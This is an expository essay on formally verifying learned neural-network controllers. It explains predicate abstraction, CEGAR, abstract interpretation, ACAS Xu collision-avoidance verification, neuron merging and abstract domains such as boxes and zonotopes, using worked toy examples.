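# Who chooses the abstraction when a learned controller is formally verified

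## What an abstraction is and how it decides what can be proven

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to establish what a system can and cannot do. Unlike testing, which tries a system in some situations, a proof covers all of them. Engineers have long applied formal verification to processor designs and communication protocols, which follow explicit rules. More recently, researchers have turned to controllers that are neural networks trained to choose actions rather than programmed rule by rule. This work is young. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2023) gathered 18 papers on testing or verifying such networks, more than half of them from 2022 or the first months of 2023.

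A proof about a controller has to cover a huge number of situations, often infinitely many, so a computer can't check them one at a time. The verifier (the program that carries out the proof) instead works on an abstraction, a smaller description that treats many situations as one. A person who knows the system, an algorithm that reacts to failed proofs, or a trained model may choose the abstraction. The choice matters because a safe controller can look unsafe in a badly chosen abstraction, and then the proof fails.

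### The system and the claim about it

A policy, or learned controller, is a trained function, usually a neural network, that maps the current state or observation to an action. Whether a policy is safe depends on what its actions do, so the verifier also needs an environment model, a formal description of which states exist and what each action does to them. In *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann write this model as a list of variables, each with a bounded range of whole numbers, and a list of operators. An operator has a guard (the condition under which it applies), an action label and an update to the variables. Two operators may share a label, so one action can have several possible outcomes. The network has one input per variable and one output per action, and the policy takes the action with the highest output.

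The closed loop is the policy and its environment running together over many steps. Mazouni and colleagues point out that most work on verifying neural networks concerns single calls to the network, such as classifying one image. Safety over time is a different problem because each action determines which state the network receives next. The claim to prove is called a safety property, and it consists of a start condition and an unsafe condition. The policy is safe if the closed loop never gets from a state that meets the start condition to a state that meets the unsafe condition.

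A toy system can show most of what can go right and wrong with an abstraction. A cart sits on a track with twelve positions, x = 0 to x = 11. Its two actions are "forward", which adds 2 to x and is available when x ≤ 9, and "back", which subtracts 1 and is available when x ≥ 1. The cart starts at x = 0 or x = 1, and positions with x ≥ 10 are unsafe. The policy goes forward when x is 0 to 4, back when x is 5 to 7, and forward again when x is 8 or more.

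The last part of that rule would be a mistake at position 8, but the cart never gets there. From 0 it moves to 2, 4 and 6, then repeats the cycle 5, 4, 6. From 1 it moves to 3, 5 and 4 and joins the same cycle. Someone who inspected the policy one decision at a time would object to its choices at 8 and 9. They would have to analyze the closed loop to see that those choices never come up.

### Grouping states without missing a danger

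With twelve positions, one can list what happens. But the number of states is the product of the numbers of values the variables can take, so ten variables with a hundred values each give 10^20 states, and real-valued variables give infinitely many. This "state explosion" has been a problem throughout the history of model checking, the automatic checking of a system model against a specification.

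Once the policy is fixed, many states never occur, so Vinzent and colleagues used plain enumeration of the states the policy reaches as a baseline to beat. Enumeration becomes difficult when the start condition covers a vast number of states, or when actions have several outcomes and the possibilities multiply.

The alternative is to reason about sets of states. A concrete state is one exact state of the system, and an abstract state is a set of concrete states that the verifier treats as one. The verifier adds a transition from abstract state A to abstract state B if at least one concrete state in A has a step into B. An abstract state counts as a start state if it contains a concrete start state, and as unsafe if it contains an unsafe one. These rules err on the side of caution, so the result is an over-approximation, which has all the behaviour of the modelled system and usually some extra.

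If the abstraction is safe, then the modelled system is safe too. Any path in the system from a start state to an unsafe state would give an unsafe path in the abstraction, found by replacing each concrete state with the abstract state that contains it. This works because each concrete step has a matching abstract transition, the first abstract state counts as a start state, and the last counts as unsafe. So if the verifier searches the abstraction and finds no unsafe path, the system has none either. A method with this guarantee is sound, meaning that it never declares an unsafe system safe, relative to the given environment model and safety property.

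An unsafe path in the abstraction does not prove that the modelled system is unsafe. An abstract path can combine steps that belong to different concrete states. The system may reach one state in A, while the path's next step starts from another state in A that the system never reaches. A path to an unsafe state that exists only in the abstraction is called a spurious counterexample, or false alarm. The checking algorithm in *Partial Completeness of Abstract Fixpoint Checking* (Cousot, 2000) therefore returns either "true" or "I don't know", and never "false".

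### Abstraction by predicates

The best-known way of forming the groups is predicate abstraction, which uses yes-or-no statements about states, called predicates, and puts together the states for which the same predicates are true. Graf and Saidi introduced it in 1997 in *Construction of Abstract State Graphs with PVS*. A user supplied the predicates, and an automatic theorem prover worked out the abstraction. For each abstract state, possible step and predicate, the prover tried to show that the predicate always holds after the step, or that it never does. If both attempts failed, the tool left that predicate open, which makes the abstraction coarser but keeps it sound. Graf and Saidi tested the method on a message-retransmission protocol from Philips, allowing packets of any size and any limit on retries, which made the state space infinite. They used 19 predicates taken from the protocol's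 own conditions. These allow more than half a million combinations of true and false, but the search reached only 475 abstract states, in five hours on a workstation of the time. Earlier proofs of the same protocol had required people to supply powerful auxiliary facts by hand.

Policy predicate abstraction (PPA), which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann introduced, keeps only the transitions that the policy takes. To determine whether A leads to B under a given action, the verifier checks whether A contains a state in which the policy chooses that action and the action leads into B. It does this using an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic constraints can be satisfied together. Every neuron of the network adds constraints, so each check can take a lot of computation.

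For the cart, the obvious first predicate is the unsafe condition itself, x ≥ 10. It yields two abstract states, positions 0 to 9 and positions 10 to 11. The first contains the start, but it also contains positions 8 and 9, from which the policy moves to 10 and 11 respectively. The abstraction therefore has a transition from the state containing the start directly to the unsafe state, and the verifier raises a false alarm.

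Suppose someone now adds the predicate "x is even". The verifier then has four abstract states instead of two, but the extra detail doesn't help. Positions 0 and 8 are both even and below 10, so they still share an abstract state, and the abstraction still includes the step from 8 to 10 as one the cart might take from the start.

Working backwards from the unsafe condition, x ≥ 10, gives a better candidate. The weakest precondition of a condition is the largest set of states from which a step always makes the condition true. For a simple update, it can be found by substitution. "Forward" replaces x by x + 2, so x ≥ 10 holds after the step exactly when x + 2 ≥ 10 held before it, which means x ≥ 8. With x ≥ 8 as a predicate, positions 0 to 7 form their own group. The policy moves positions 0 to 4 to between 2 and 6, and positions 5 to 7 to between 4 and 6. No step leaves the group, and the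 group contains every start state and no unsafe state, so the proof is complete.

| Predicates | Abstract states | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 10 | 0–9; 10–11 | False alarm |
| x ≥ 10, x is even | 0, 2, 4, 6, 8; 1, 3, 5, 7, 9; 10; 11 | False alarm |
| x ≥ 10, x ≥ 8 | 0–7; 8–9; 10–11 | Proof |
| x ≥ 8 | 0–7; 8–11 | Proof |

The bottom row uses one predicate and two abstract states, the same as the top row. Whether the proof succeeds here depends on where the predicate divides the state space and has little to do with the amount of detail.

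The proof above also depends on restricting the cart to the actions the policy chooses. If the cart could take any available action at any position, it could go forward five times, from 0 to 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10. The system is therefore unsafe without the policy, and no choice of predicates can prove it safe.

### Letting failed proofs choose

Graf and Saidi's user had to think of the predicates, or at least approve the ones the tool proposed. In 2000 *Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, automated the step from a failed proof to a finer abstraction. The full account followed in 2003 as *Counterexample-Guided Abstraction Refinement for Symbolic Model Checking*. The method, called CEGAR, builds a first abstraction from the conditions in the system description and checks it. If the check finds an unsafe path, the tool replays that path on the concrete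 model. If the path is also possible there, it is a real error, and the tool reports it. Otherwise the tool finds the abstract state where the replay fails, splits it to remove the path, and checks again. For a finite model this loop must end, since at worst it splits every abstract state into single concrete states, but it can end much sooner. Three rounds of refinement were enough for a Fujitsu chip design with about 500 latches, which the existing tools that the group tried could not verify, and the work exposed a subtle error in the design.

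On the cart, CEGAR would begin with the false alarm from x ≥ 10. Replaying the path from the start positions 0 and 1 leads to 2 and 3, not to 10 or beyond, so the path is spurious. Clarke and colleagues sort the states in the group where the replay fails into three kinds. The replay reaches the "dead-end" states (here 0 and 1), but they have no step into the next group. The "bad" states (8 and 9) have such a step, but the replay does not reach them. The remaining states (2 to 7) are "irrelevant". The refinement must separate the dead-end states from the bad ones, and it may put the irrelevant states on either side.

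An automatic method can use that freedom well or badly. Any dividing line x ≥ c with c from 2 to 8 removes this false alarm, but only c = 7 and c = 8 finish the proof. If the line is x ≥ 2, the next check finds a new spurious path, from 0–1 through 2–9 to 10–11, and the abstraction has to be refined again. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the coarsest refinement that removes a given counterexample is NP-hard, meaning that no fast general algorithm is likely to exist, and their proof relies heavily on irrelevant states. Their tool uses a quick rule that gives a correct split, though sometimes a finer one than necessary.

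Weakest preconditions are another such rule. Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann use them in *Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* when extending CEGAR to neural policies, where some false alarms come from the network's own decisions. For the cart, the substitution produces x ≥ 8 in the first round.

### Choosing a family of sets in advance

Abstract interpretation, which Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, is older and more general than both methods. It runs a system on sets of states drawn from a fixed family, called the abstract domain, instead of on single states. If the exact result of a step is not in the family, the analysis uses a larger set that is, so it never misses a reachable state. *On Abstraction in Software Verification* (Cousot and Cousot, 2002) illustrates this with a program that counts from 0 to some number n. With intervals as the family, the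 analysis finds automatically that the counter stays between 0 and n and equals n at the end. A few tailor-made sets would be enough for any one value of n, but an analyser that must handle every n needs an infinite family and a rule for jumping to a larger set when the iteration would otherwise never stop. In program analysis, a specialist designs the domain once for all programs in a language, and the user has little scope to tune it. In model checking with abstractions, the end user designs one for each program.

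An interval analysis of the cart needs no predicate. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and repeatedly adds the positions that the policy can reach in one more step, which gives 0 to 3, then 0 to 5, then 0 to 6. A further step adds nothing, so the cart never reaches 10. Someone still had to choose intervals, a family of sets that happens to contain the right one. The same analysis would fail with a family that records only whether x is even or odd.

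Refinement from counterexamples does not always make up for a poor family of abstractions. Cousot and Cousot give the example of a loop in which one variable counts down from 100 in ones while another counts up from −200 in twos, and the claim is that both reach zero together. The claim is easy to prove with a domain of linear equations, which can express the relation between the two variables. They argue that predicate refinement may not be precise enough because its extrapolation from individual cases is weaker. According to the overview *Abstract Interpretation*, no tool can be sound, always terminate and never raise a false alarm on every program, though some industrial tools come close for particular families of programs and properties.

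### Why a good predicate always exists and is still hard to find

All three methods succeed on the cart because each finds an invariant that contains no unsafe state. An invariant is a set of states that contains all start states and that the closed loop never leaves. Cousot proved that, in general, an abstract check that terminates will confirm a true safety claim exactly when the abstraction can express at least one invariant that excludes the unsafe states.

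The cart has exactly two such sets. One is positions 0 to 6, which are all the positions the cart can reach. The other adds position 7, which the cart never reaches but from which it would stay safe. Adding 8 or 9 would let in the unsafe region. So the two dividing lines that worked, x ≥ 7 and x ≥ 8, are the only single lines that could have worked. "x is even" could not have worked, because no combination of its groups gives either set.

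The predicate "this state is reachable from the start" is enough on its own to prove any safe system safe. It splits the states into two groups. Every start state is in the reachable group, and no step leaves that group, because a step from a reachable state always leads to a reachable state. Since the system is safe, every unsafe state is in the other group.

This is of no direct use, because finding out which states satisfy the predicate means solving the original problem. The predicate must also be in a form a solver can use, and the exact set of reachable states may have no short description. A good abstraction often works because it is deliberately less exact than that set. The cart shows this on a small scale. If it starts only at 0, it visits 0, 2, 4, 5 and 6. That set is awkward to write down because it skips 1 and 3, while x ≤ 7 is simple and proves the same claim.

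Cousot and Cousot doubt that choosing predicates saves much work. They argue that finding an adequate abstract model is logically equivalent to finding an invariant, and that proving the model sound is equivalent to proving that the invariant holds. In their view, the human effort has only moved from assisting a prover to designing a model. Graf and Saidi agree that supplying a predicate is similar to supplying an auxiliary invariant, but consider it easier because the user doesn't have to state when the predicate is true and when it is false.

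Both positions seem right, but about different things. The equivalence holds in logic, because an abstraction that yields a proof always contains an invariant. But someone can suggest twenty relevant statements and leave the verifier to search through their combinations, which computers do well. The relevant statements still have to be found, and no algorithm can do that in every case when the state space is infinite. *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems* (2024) shows that no algorithm can decide, for all neural controllers, whether the closed loop reaches a given set of states, even when the controlled physical system is trivial and the network has a fixed depth and three inputs and outputs.

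### Choices that cost a proof and choices that change its meaning

With every bad choice so far, a true claim stayed unproven because the verifier raised a false alarm or would have needed more time. That is annoying, but it doesn't mislead anyone who treats the answer as inconclusive.

The environment model, the start condition and the unsafe condition are also choices, but they affect the proof differently. Suppose the real cart sometimes slips and travels four positions where the model allows two. From position 4, which it visits regularly, it can then land on 8, where the policy moves it forward to 10. The proof with x ≥ 8 is still valid, but only for a cart that does not slip.

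The same can happen with the other two parts. If an operator sets the real cart down at 8, the proof doesn't apply, because it covers only starts at 0 and 1. Vinzent and colleagues note that each of their safety results holds for one start condition and that another condition requires a new run. And if the danger begins at x = 6 because somebody measured the track wrongly, the cart that the verifier declared safe drives into it on its third move from 0.

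Refinement cannot fix any of this. CEGAR decides whether a counterexample is spurious by replaying it on the concrete model, so it assumes the model is correct. In the finite case, it guarantees that the final abstraction and the model agree on the property. More rounds bring the abstraction closer to the model without reducing the difference between the model and the physical cart. The output doesn't reveal this difference, because a proof about an inaccurate model looks the same as a proof about an accurate one.

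A model that allows more than reality does, such as slips that never occur, is itself an over-approximation, so a proof about it still holds for the real system. A proof also holds if the start condition is too wide or the unsafe condition is too broad. These mistakes can again prevent a proof even when the real system is safe, and refinement will not remove the counterexample because it is genuine in the model. The dangerous mistakes are omissions of a possible outcome, a starting position or a hazard.

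Mazouni and colleagues write that the predicate method for neural policies requires full access to the network, a formal model of the decision problem and predicates supplied by hand. They consider the last requirement the most important limitation, which is a fair judgement about effort. But for someone deciding whether to trust the result, the formal model deserves more scrutiny, because a failed proof at least draws attention to poor predicates. Cousot and Cousot observed in 2002 that the model given to a model checker is usually already an abstraction of the real system, often made by hand, and that its correctness is not discussed.

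## Aircraft collision avoidance: regions written by experts and merged neurons

One of the most popular test cases for neural network verification is a prototype of ACAS Xu, the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. ACAS Xu gives its own aircraft (the "ownship") a turn advisory when another aircraft (the "intruder") comes near. Its designers computed the advisories in advance and stored them in a lookup table. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for use on certified avionics hardware, so researchers trained neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes to replace it.

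The controller consists of 45 networks, one for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values of the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its relative heading and the speeds of the two aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right, and the controller issues the advisory with the lowest score. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong one by 3. Each network has six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise, a rule called ReLU.

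Developers had tested the collision avoidance system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) argued that these tests could not rule out faulty advisories between the tested points, so they set out to prove properties of the networks.

### One property, written out

Reluplex is an SMT solver built for ReLU networks. Every ReLU has two cases, so a naive solver may have to check 2^300 combinations for one ACAS Xu network. Reluplex lets a tentative solution violate some of the ReLU rules, repairs the violations one by one, and splits a neuron into its two cases only when repairs keep failing. Reluplex solved all eight simple test queries, while two general-purpose SMT solvers solved two each and two others solved none within four hours.

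Katz and colleagues then checked ten properties that describe sensible behaviour. The third concerns an intruder directly ahead and flying towards the ownship. Its input condition is a box, meaning one range per input:

| Input | Range |
|---|---|
| Distance | 1,500 to 1,800 feet |
| Direction of the intruder | within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead |
| Relative heading | at least 3.10 radians, almost exactly opposite |
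| Ownship speed | at least 980 feet per second |
| Intruder speed | at least 960 feet per second |

The output condition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score, so the network must command a turn everywhere in the box.

People chose this box. *An Abstraction-Based Framework for Neural Network Verification* (Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz, 2019) notes that formulating the ACAS Xu properties required input from human experts. The properties cover regions where the right kind of advisory is obvious and should not vary. The network should not advise unnecessary turns when the intruder is far away, strong turns when the vertical separation is large, or stray advisories in a region where only one response is appropriate. The appendix to *Reluplex* lists the exact bounds without deriving them.

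The box acts as an abstract state, since one verdict covers every input in it. But the solver works on the original network rather than a simplified version, so apart from rounding errors, any counterexample is a real input with a wrong output. The experts' choice of box therefore causes no false alarms, but it does determine which inputs the proof covers.

Reluplex proved that Property 3 held on all 42 networks to which it applied, in just under eight hours of total computing time. But the property's input region fills only about one part in 40 million, by volume, of the input space for which the designers built the networks. Property 7, which forbids strong turns at large vertical separation, covers that entire space for a single network, and Reluplex ran out of time trying to verify it. A property that covers a larger region is more informative but usually harder to prove.

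The researchers responded differently to two of the failures. Property 2 required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advisory when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the researchers then decided that the behaviour was acceptable and the expectation mistaken, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their previous advisory. Property 8 exposed an input on which a network disagreed with the lookup table, and they planned to fix this by retraining.

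### What a single decision leaves out

A property of this kind contains no model of how the aircraft move, so it can't establish that they avoid each other.

At the speeds in Property 3's box, the aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second. From 1,800 feet apart, they come within 500 feet of each other in about two thirds of a second. Even a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by less than 20 feet in that time, so if they are at the same altitude, they have a near-collision whatever the network outputs. An advisory could have helped only much earlier, at a distance outside the box. Property 3 is still worth checking, because a network that failed it would behave very oddly, but it tests the network's consistency and provides little evidence about whether the aircraft will avoid a collision. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method with an analysis of the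 aircraft's motion to verify that following the advisories prevents collisions.

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, addressed that closed-loop question for the full operating range. The aircraft start more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range at which the system becomes active. A state is unsafe if the horizontal distance is below 500 feet and no vertical separation remains. In their environment model, both aircraft keep a constant speed, the intruder flies straight, the sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each advisory exactly and immediately. The controller issues a new advisory every second.

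Their abstraction is a grid. The first version had cells 500 feet wide in position, 100 feet per second in speed and 1.5 degrees in heading. Before the network runs, the controller rounds the state to a representative point of its cell, a step called quantization, so all states in a cell get the same advisory. The verifier can find the advisory for a cell by running the network once and never has to reason about individual neurons.

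The search then runs backwards from the collisions. Bak and Tran cut the unsafe states into about 1.27 million pieces. For each piece, the verifier computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier, drops the cells in which the network would have issued a different advisory, and repeats the step with what is left. If the search reaches a start state, it has found a path to a collision. If no predecessors remain for any piece and the search has not reached a start state, the rounded system is safe.

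A path found this way belongs to the rounded controller, so the verifier replays it without rounding. If the original networks avoid the collision, the method halves one of the cell sizes and searches again. The loop resembles CEGAR, but the grid defines a slightly different controller instead of over-approximating the original. A safety proof for the rounded controller therefore does not carry over to the original, however fine the grid.

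With the coarse grid and no refinement, the search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and replays showed that the original networks collide too. In one case, a fast intruder catches a slow ownship even though the system commands a turn as soon as the intruder is in range. A longer range might fix this. In a second, more worrying case, the ownship is already moving out of the intruder's path when the system turns it back in. In a third, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the angle to the intruder jumps from −π to π. The two values describe the same direction but are at opposite ends of the network's input range. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the cause.

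The ideal assumptions make these findings stronger. An intruder that flies straight is about the easiest kind to avoid, and noisy sensors or slow pilots can't have caused the collisions. The findings concern an early prototype, as the paper's title indicates, so they don't show how safe the system that eventually flies will be.

For proofs of safety, the same assumptions are a weakness. Bak and Tran did prove safety by restricting the ownship to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second and using a finer grid. The proof took 32 minutes and 3.7 million cases. Just below that range, at 964.1 feet per second, they found another collision in the original system. The proof doesn't cover an intruder that turns, and it holds only for the rounded controller. It also checks for collisions once per second, while two aircraft closing at 2,000 feet per second can cross the danger zone in half a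 second. Known techniques could fix this timing problem, and an operator could remove the rounding problem by flying the rounded controller. That controller would again behave like a large lookup table, which Bak and Tran regard as attractive for certification.

Random simulation would have been a poor substitute for formal verification because it rarely finds collisions. For aircraft at the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters contained 17 collisions on average. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, 150 million encounters contained about seven collisions, all with the ownship flying at 343 feet per second or slower.

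An earlier closed-loop analysis of Horizontal CAS, a simpler relative of ACAS Xu, over-approximated what the networks can do in each cell, so its safety result covers the networks themselves. It could also allow for sensor errors and pilot delay. The analysis took 227 processor hours for one fixed pair of speeds, while Bak and Tran handled the same speeds with the larger ACAS Xu networks in about a minute. These times somewhat overstate the advantage of their method, because their proof covers less.

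In *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026) describe single-decision methods, which they call "step-wise", as still the most mature class of tools. These methods can use any general network verifier. Multi-step methods need far more computation, and their over-approximation tends to grow with the number of steps. Only three entries in the survey's table of tools handle more than one step, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Marzari and colleagues also point out that a policy can be robust at each step and still become unsafe as small errors add up.

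### Merging neurons

Elboher, Gottschlich and Katz group neurons, whereas the earlier abstractions group states or inputs. They replace the network with a smaller one, verify the smaller network, and use CEGAR to correct it where it is too crude. The input box and the output condition stay the same.

Suppose the claim is that a network's single output never exceeds some number c. (A few extra neurons can turn claims about several outputs into this form.) A stand-in is sound if its output is at least as high as the original's for every input, because if the stand-in never exceeds c, the original can't either. So merging neurons may raise the output but must not lower it.

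That requires knowing whether each neuron raises or lowers the network's output. In an ordinary network, a neuron often does both, through different connections. The method therefore first splits neurons into copies, each of which keeps all the incoming connections. One copy keeps the positive outgoing weights and another the negative ones, and each of these is split again according to whether the neurons it feeds raise or lower the final output. The new network computes exactly the same function with up to four times as many neurons, and each hidden neuron now either only raises the output or only lowers it.

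Two neurons in the same layer and the same class can then be merged into one. For each incoming connection, the merged neuron gets the larger of the two weights if the class raises the output and the smaller if the class lowers it. Its weight on each outgoing connection is the sum of the two original weights.

*Tighter Abstract Queries in Neural Network Verification* (Cohen, Elboher and colleagues, 2022) includes a small network that shows how merging neurons can increase the output. One input x feeds two hidden neurons with weights 10 and 1, and these feed the output with weights 3 and 4. For positive x, the output is 3 · 10x + 4 · x = 34x. Because both neurons raise the output, they can be merged into one with incoming weight 10 and outgoing weight 3 + 4 = 7. The output then becomes 70x.

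For inputs between 20 and 21, it is true that the output never exceeds 800, since the original network reaches at most 714. But the merged network outputs 1,400 at x = 20, so the verifier reports a counterexample. The original network outputs only 680 at x = 20, so the counterexample is spurious and the two neurons must be separated again. The merged network would have been enough to prove that the output never exceeds 1,500, because it reaches at most 1,470.

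To choose which neuron to split off in a larger network, the algorithm runs the spurious counterexample through both networks and compares each original neuron with the merged neuron that represents it. It then separates a neuron whose value and incoming weights have both changed a lot. In the worst case it undoes every merge, so the earlier rounds are wasted and the verifier still has to check the whole enlarged network.

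The method works without anyone understanding what any neuron does, but the researchers did have to choose how far to merge at the start. On ACAS Xu, merging everything possible, which leaves at most four neurons per layer, nearly always worked better than starting with a network that stays accurate on some sample inputs. The researchers had expected the opposite. Merging everything may have worked better because very small networks are so quick to check that extra rounds add little time.

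Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, solved 35 of 90 queries on its own and 58 with merging. The queries covered two properties on each of the 45 networks, and each had a limit of 20 hours. Among the queries solved both with and without merging, merging reduced the median time from 63,671 seconds to 1,045.

The second experiment, on 900 robustness queries, had more mixed results. These queries ask whether a small change to a given input can make a particular other advisory score better. Researchers can write them without an aviation expert by sampling input points at random and setting one size of change for all. Merging cut the median time from about 15 seconds to 0.026 seconds on the queries that both versions solved, but it solved only 805 of the 900, while Marabou alone solved 893. Merging gives an answer almost at once if the merged network happens to suit the query, but otherwise it can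 take more time than it saves.

### Better merging, or better bounds?

*Abstraction and Refinement* (Liu, Xing and colleagues, 2022) traced part of the problem to the preparatory splitting. It found that the older method's abstract networks were often larger than the originals, averaging between 684 and 887 hidden neurons when the method succeeded, compared with 300 in an ACAS Xu network. The paper's tool, NARv, sorts neurons only by whether they raise or lower the output, which at most doubles the network. It can also "freeze" a neuron, replacing it with a constant at least as high (or as low) as any value the neuron can take. Freezing is sometimes much more accurate than merging two neurons with very different weights.

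Undoing these steps in an arbitrary order can produce a network that no longer over-approximates the original, so NARv records which steps depend on which. With an hour per query and the largest input changes tested, NARv verified 886 of 900 robustness queries. The older method verified 327 or 233, depending on how its first abstraction was chosen. The abstract networks with which NARv succeeded had 210 to 271 hidden neurons on average, fewer than the originals.

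Cohen and colleagues changed the claim along with the network. If merging raises the output by at least d for every input in the box, the verifier can raise the limit by d. In the small example, the merged network outputs at least 1,400 and the original at most 714, so d is 686 and the limit rises from 800 to 1,486. The merged network stays below the new limit, and the proof succeeds without splitting. On ACAS Xu, this version finished 851 of 900 robustness queries within two hours each, and the older method finished 397.

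The explanation for this improvement is doubtful, however. To compute d, the tool needs an upper bound on the original network's output, and in the example that bound, 714, already proves that the output never exceeds 800. Whenever the raised limit leads to a proof, this bound alone would have been enough. The tool calculates d as the merged network's lower bound minus the original's upper bound. If the merged network stays within the raised limit, then its lower bound does too, and subtraction shows that the original's upper bound was already within the old limit. The experiments fit this reading, since with the crudest way of computing bounds, the new version also finished just 397 queries. Cohen and colleagues attribute the improvement to changing the property, but much of it seems to have come from good bounds on the original network.

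### Checking the abstraction independently

All these results assume that the programs are free of errors. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic for speed and, although it monitors the rounding error, does not guarantee soundness. Merging adds another program that could contain a bug. If that program picks the smaller weight where it should pick the larger, the verifier may correctly prove a claim about a network that doesn't over-approximate the original.

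A verifier can address this by producing a proof that a separate, simpler program checks. Some network verifiers already do so, but not for abstract networks. In *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks*, Elboher, Isac and colleagues (2025) propose a proof in two parts. The first part shows that the abstract network satisfies the claim, and Marabou can already generate such proofs after a small translation. The second part, which is new, shows that if the abstract network satisfies the claim, the original network does too.

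The new part uses the merging method of CORA, a toolbox that computes reachable sets. CORA removes a group of neurons with similar ranges of values and adds the range of their combined contribution to the next layer. In the paper's example, three neurons have the ranges [0, 0], [0, 0] and [0.09, 0.11] and outgoing weights of 1, 1 and −5. CORA deletes them and adds the interval from −0.55 to −0.45 to the output neuron. A checker can repeat this multiplication and confirm that all other weights are unchanged. It works layer by layer and needs only the original network, the claim and the proposed abstract network. Because it doesn't have to find a good abstraction, it can use slow, exact arithmetic.

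The 2025 paper describes this as work in progress and leaves the implementation and measurements for later. Smaller networks could plausibly also give smaller proofs, because the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of case splits, but the paper does not test this.

If the scheme works in practice, users will no longer have to trust the people who programmed the verifier and the merging tool. They will instead have to trust the checker, which should be a much simpler program. They will still depend on the experts who wrote the box and the output condition, because the checker takes both as given.

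## The shape of the sets: boxes, zonotopes and templates

The experts who wrote the ACAS Xu properties used boxes to mark which inputs a proof should cover. A verifier also needs sets for the values inside the network, its outputs and, in a closed loop, the states after each step. The exact sets soon have too many corners to compute, so the verifier encloses them in simpler shapes. Whoever builds or configures the tool picks the family of shapes, called the abstract domain.

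### How each shape passes through a network

A ReLU network alternates affine layers, which compute weighted sums and add constants, with layers of ReLUs.

Interval analysis, which the machine learning literature calls interval bound propagation, passes a box (one range per variable) through the network by computing the range of each output from the ranges of the inputs. ReLUs are easy to handle, since a range from l to u becomes ReLU(l) to ReLU(u). Affine layers lose precision because a box cannot represent a relationship between two values. *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks* (Baader, Mirman and Vechev, 2019) illustrates this with the expression x − x, which is always 0. For x between 0 and 1, interval analysis subtracts one range from the other and gets −1 to 1.

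A zonotope consists of a centre and a list of line segments. It contains every point reachable from the centre by adding a multiple between −1 and 1 of each segment, so in the plane it is a polygon that looks the same after half a turn. One segment can move several variables at once, which lets a zonotope express relations between them. An affine layer maps the centre and segments to new ones without losing precision. A ReLU loses precision if its input can be either negative or positive. The usual rule, described in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), encloses the bent graph of the ReLU between two parallel lines.

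Linear-bound domains drop the requirement that the lines be parallel. For each neuron, they keep one lower and one upper bound on its value, each a linear function of the network's inputs. The best-known versions are DeepPoly and CROWN, which *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes as mathematically identical. At a ReLU, the lower line usually has slope 0 or 1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower lines, which gives the smallest convex shape around the ReLU's graph, but the number of constraints can grow exponentially with the network's depth.

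For template polyhedra, the user fixes a finite list of directions, called the template. For each direction, the analysis finds how far the set extends that way and places a flat face there. The polyhedron is the region behind all the faces. In the plane, the four directions along the axes give a box, and adding the four diagonals gives an octagon. The analysis can move the faces but can't change their orientation. After an affine layer, linear programming can find the tightest position for each face, but the result is exact only if the template includes the directions of all the new set's faces. A ReLU bends the set, so finding the tightest face means considering both the neuron's active and inactive cases.

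For an input v between −1 and 1, the exact graph of ReLU(v) is a line with no area. All of an enclosure's area is therefore error, so we can compare enclosures by their areas.

| Domain | Affine layer | Lower limit of ReLU(v) | Upper limit of ReLU(v) | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Loses relations | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Zonotope | Exact | v/2 | v/2 + 1/2 | 1 |
| Linear bounds | Exact | 0, or else v | v/2 + 1/2 | 1 |
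| Octagon template | Tightest octagon | Larger of 0 and v | Smaller of 1 and v + 1 | 1 |
| Triangle | Exact | Larger of 0 and v | v/2 + 1/2 | 1/2 |

### A system that rotates

In a closed loop, each step starts from the enclosure that the previous step produced, so errors can build up. Suppose a policy and its environment together rotate the state (x₁, x₂) by 45 degrees about the origin at each step. The system starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and states with |x₁| ≥ 2 are unsafe. Rotation doesn't change the distance to the origin, and the farthest points of the square, its corners, are √2 away, so |x₁| never exceeds √2 (about 1.41) and the system is safe.

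With boxes, the proof fails after two steps. The first step turns the square into a diamond with its corners on the axes, at distance √2 from the origin. The smallest box around the diamond is a square that reaches from −√2 to √2 in both coordinates. The second step enlarges this box by a factor of √2 again, so it reaches from −2 to 2 and touches the unsafe region. This is a false alarm, since the real states after two steps fill exactly the square they started from.

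A template with eight directions, 45 degrees apart, describes both the starting square and the diamond exactly. The square extends 1 along the axes and √2 along the diagonals. Rotating it by 45 degrees turns each template direction into the next, so the diamond extends √2 along the axes and 1 along the diagonals. One more step brings back the original square, so the two shapes together form an invariant and the analysis can stop. Within this invariant |x₁| is at most √2, so the system is safe for all time. Zonotopes would work equally well because a rotation is an affine operation.

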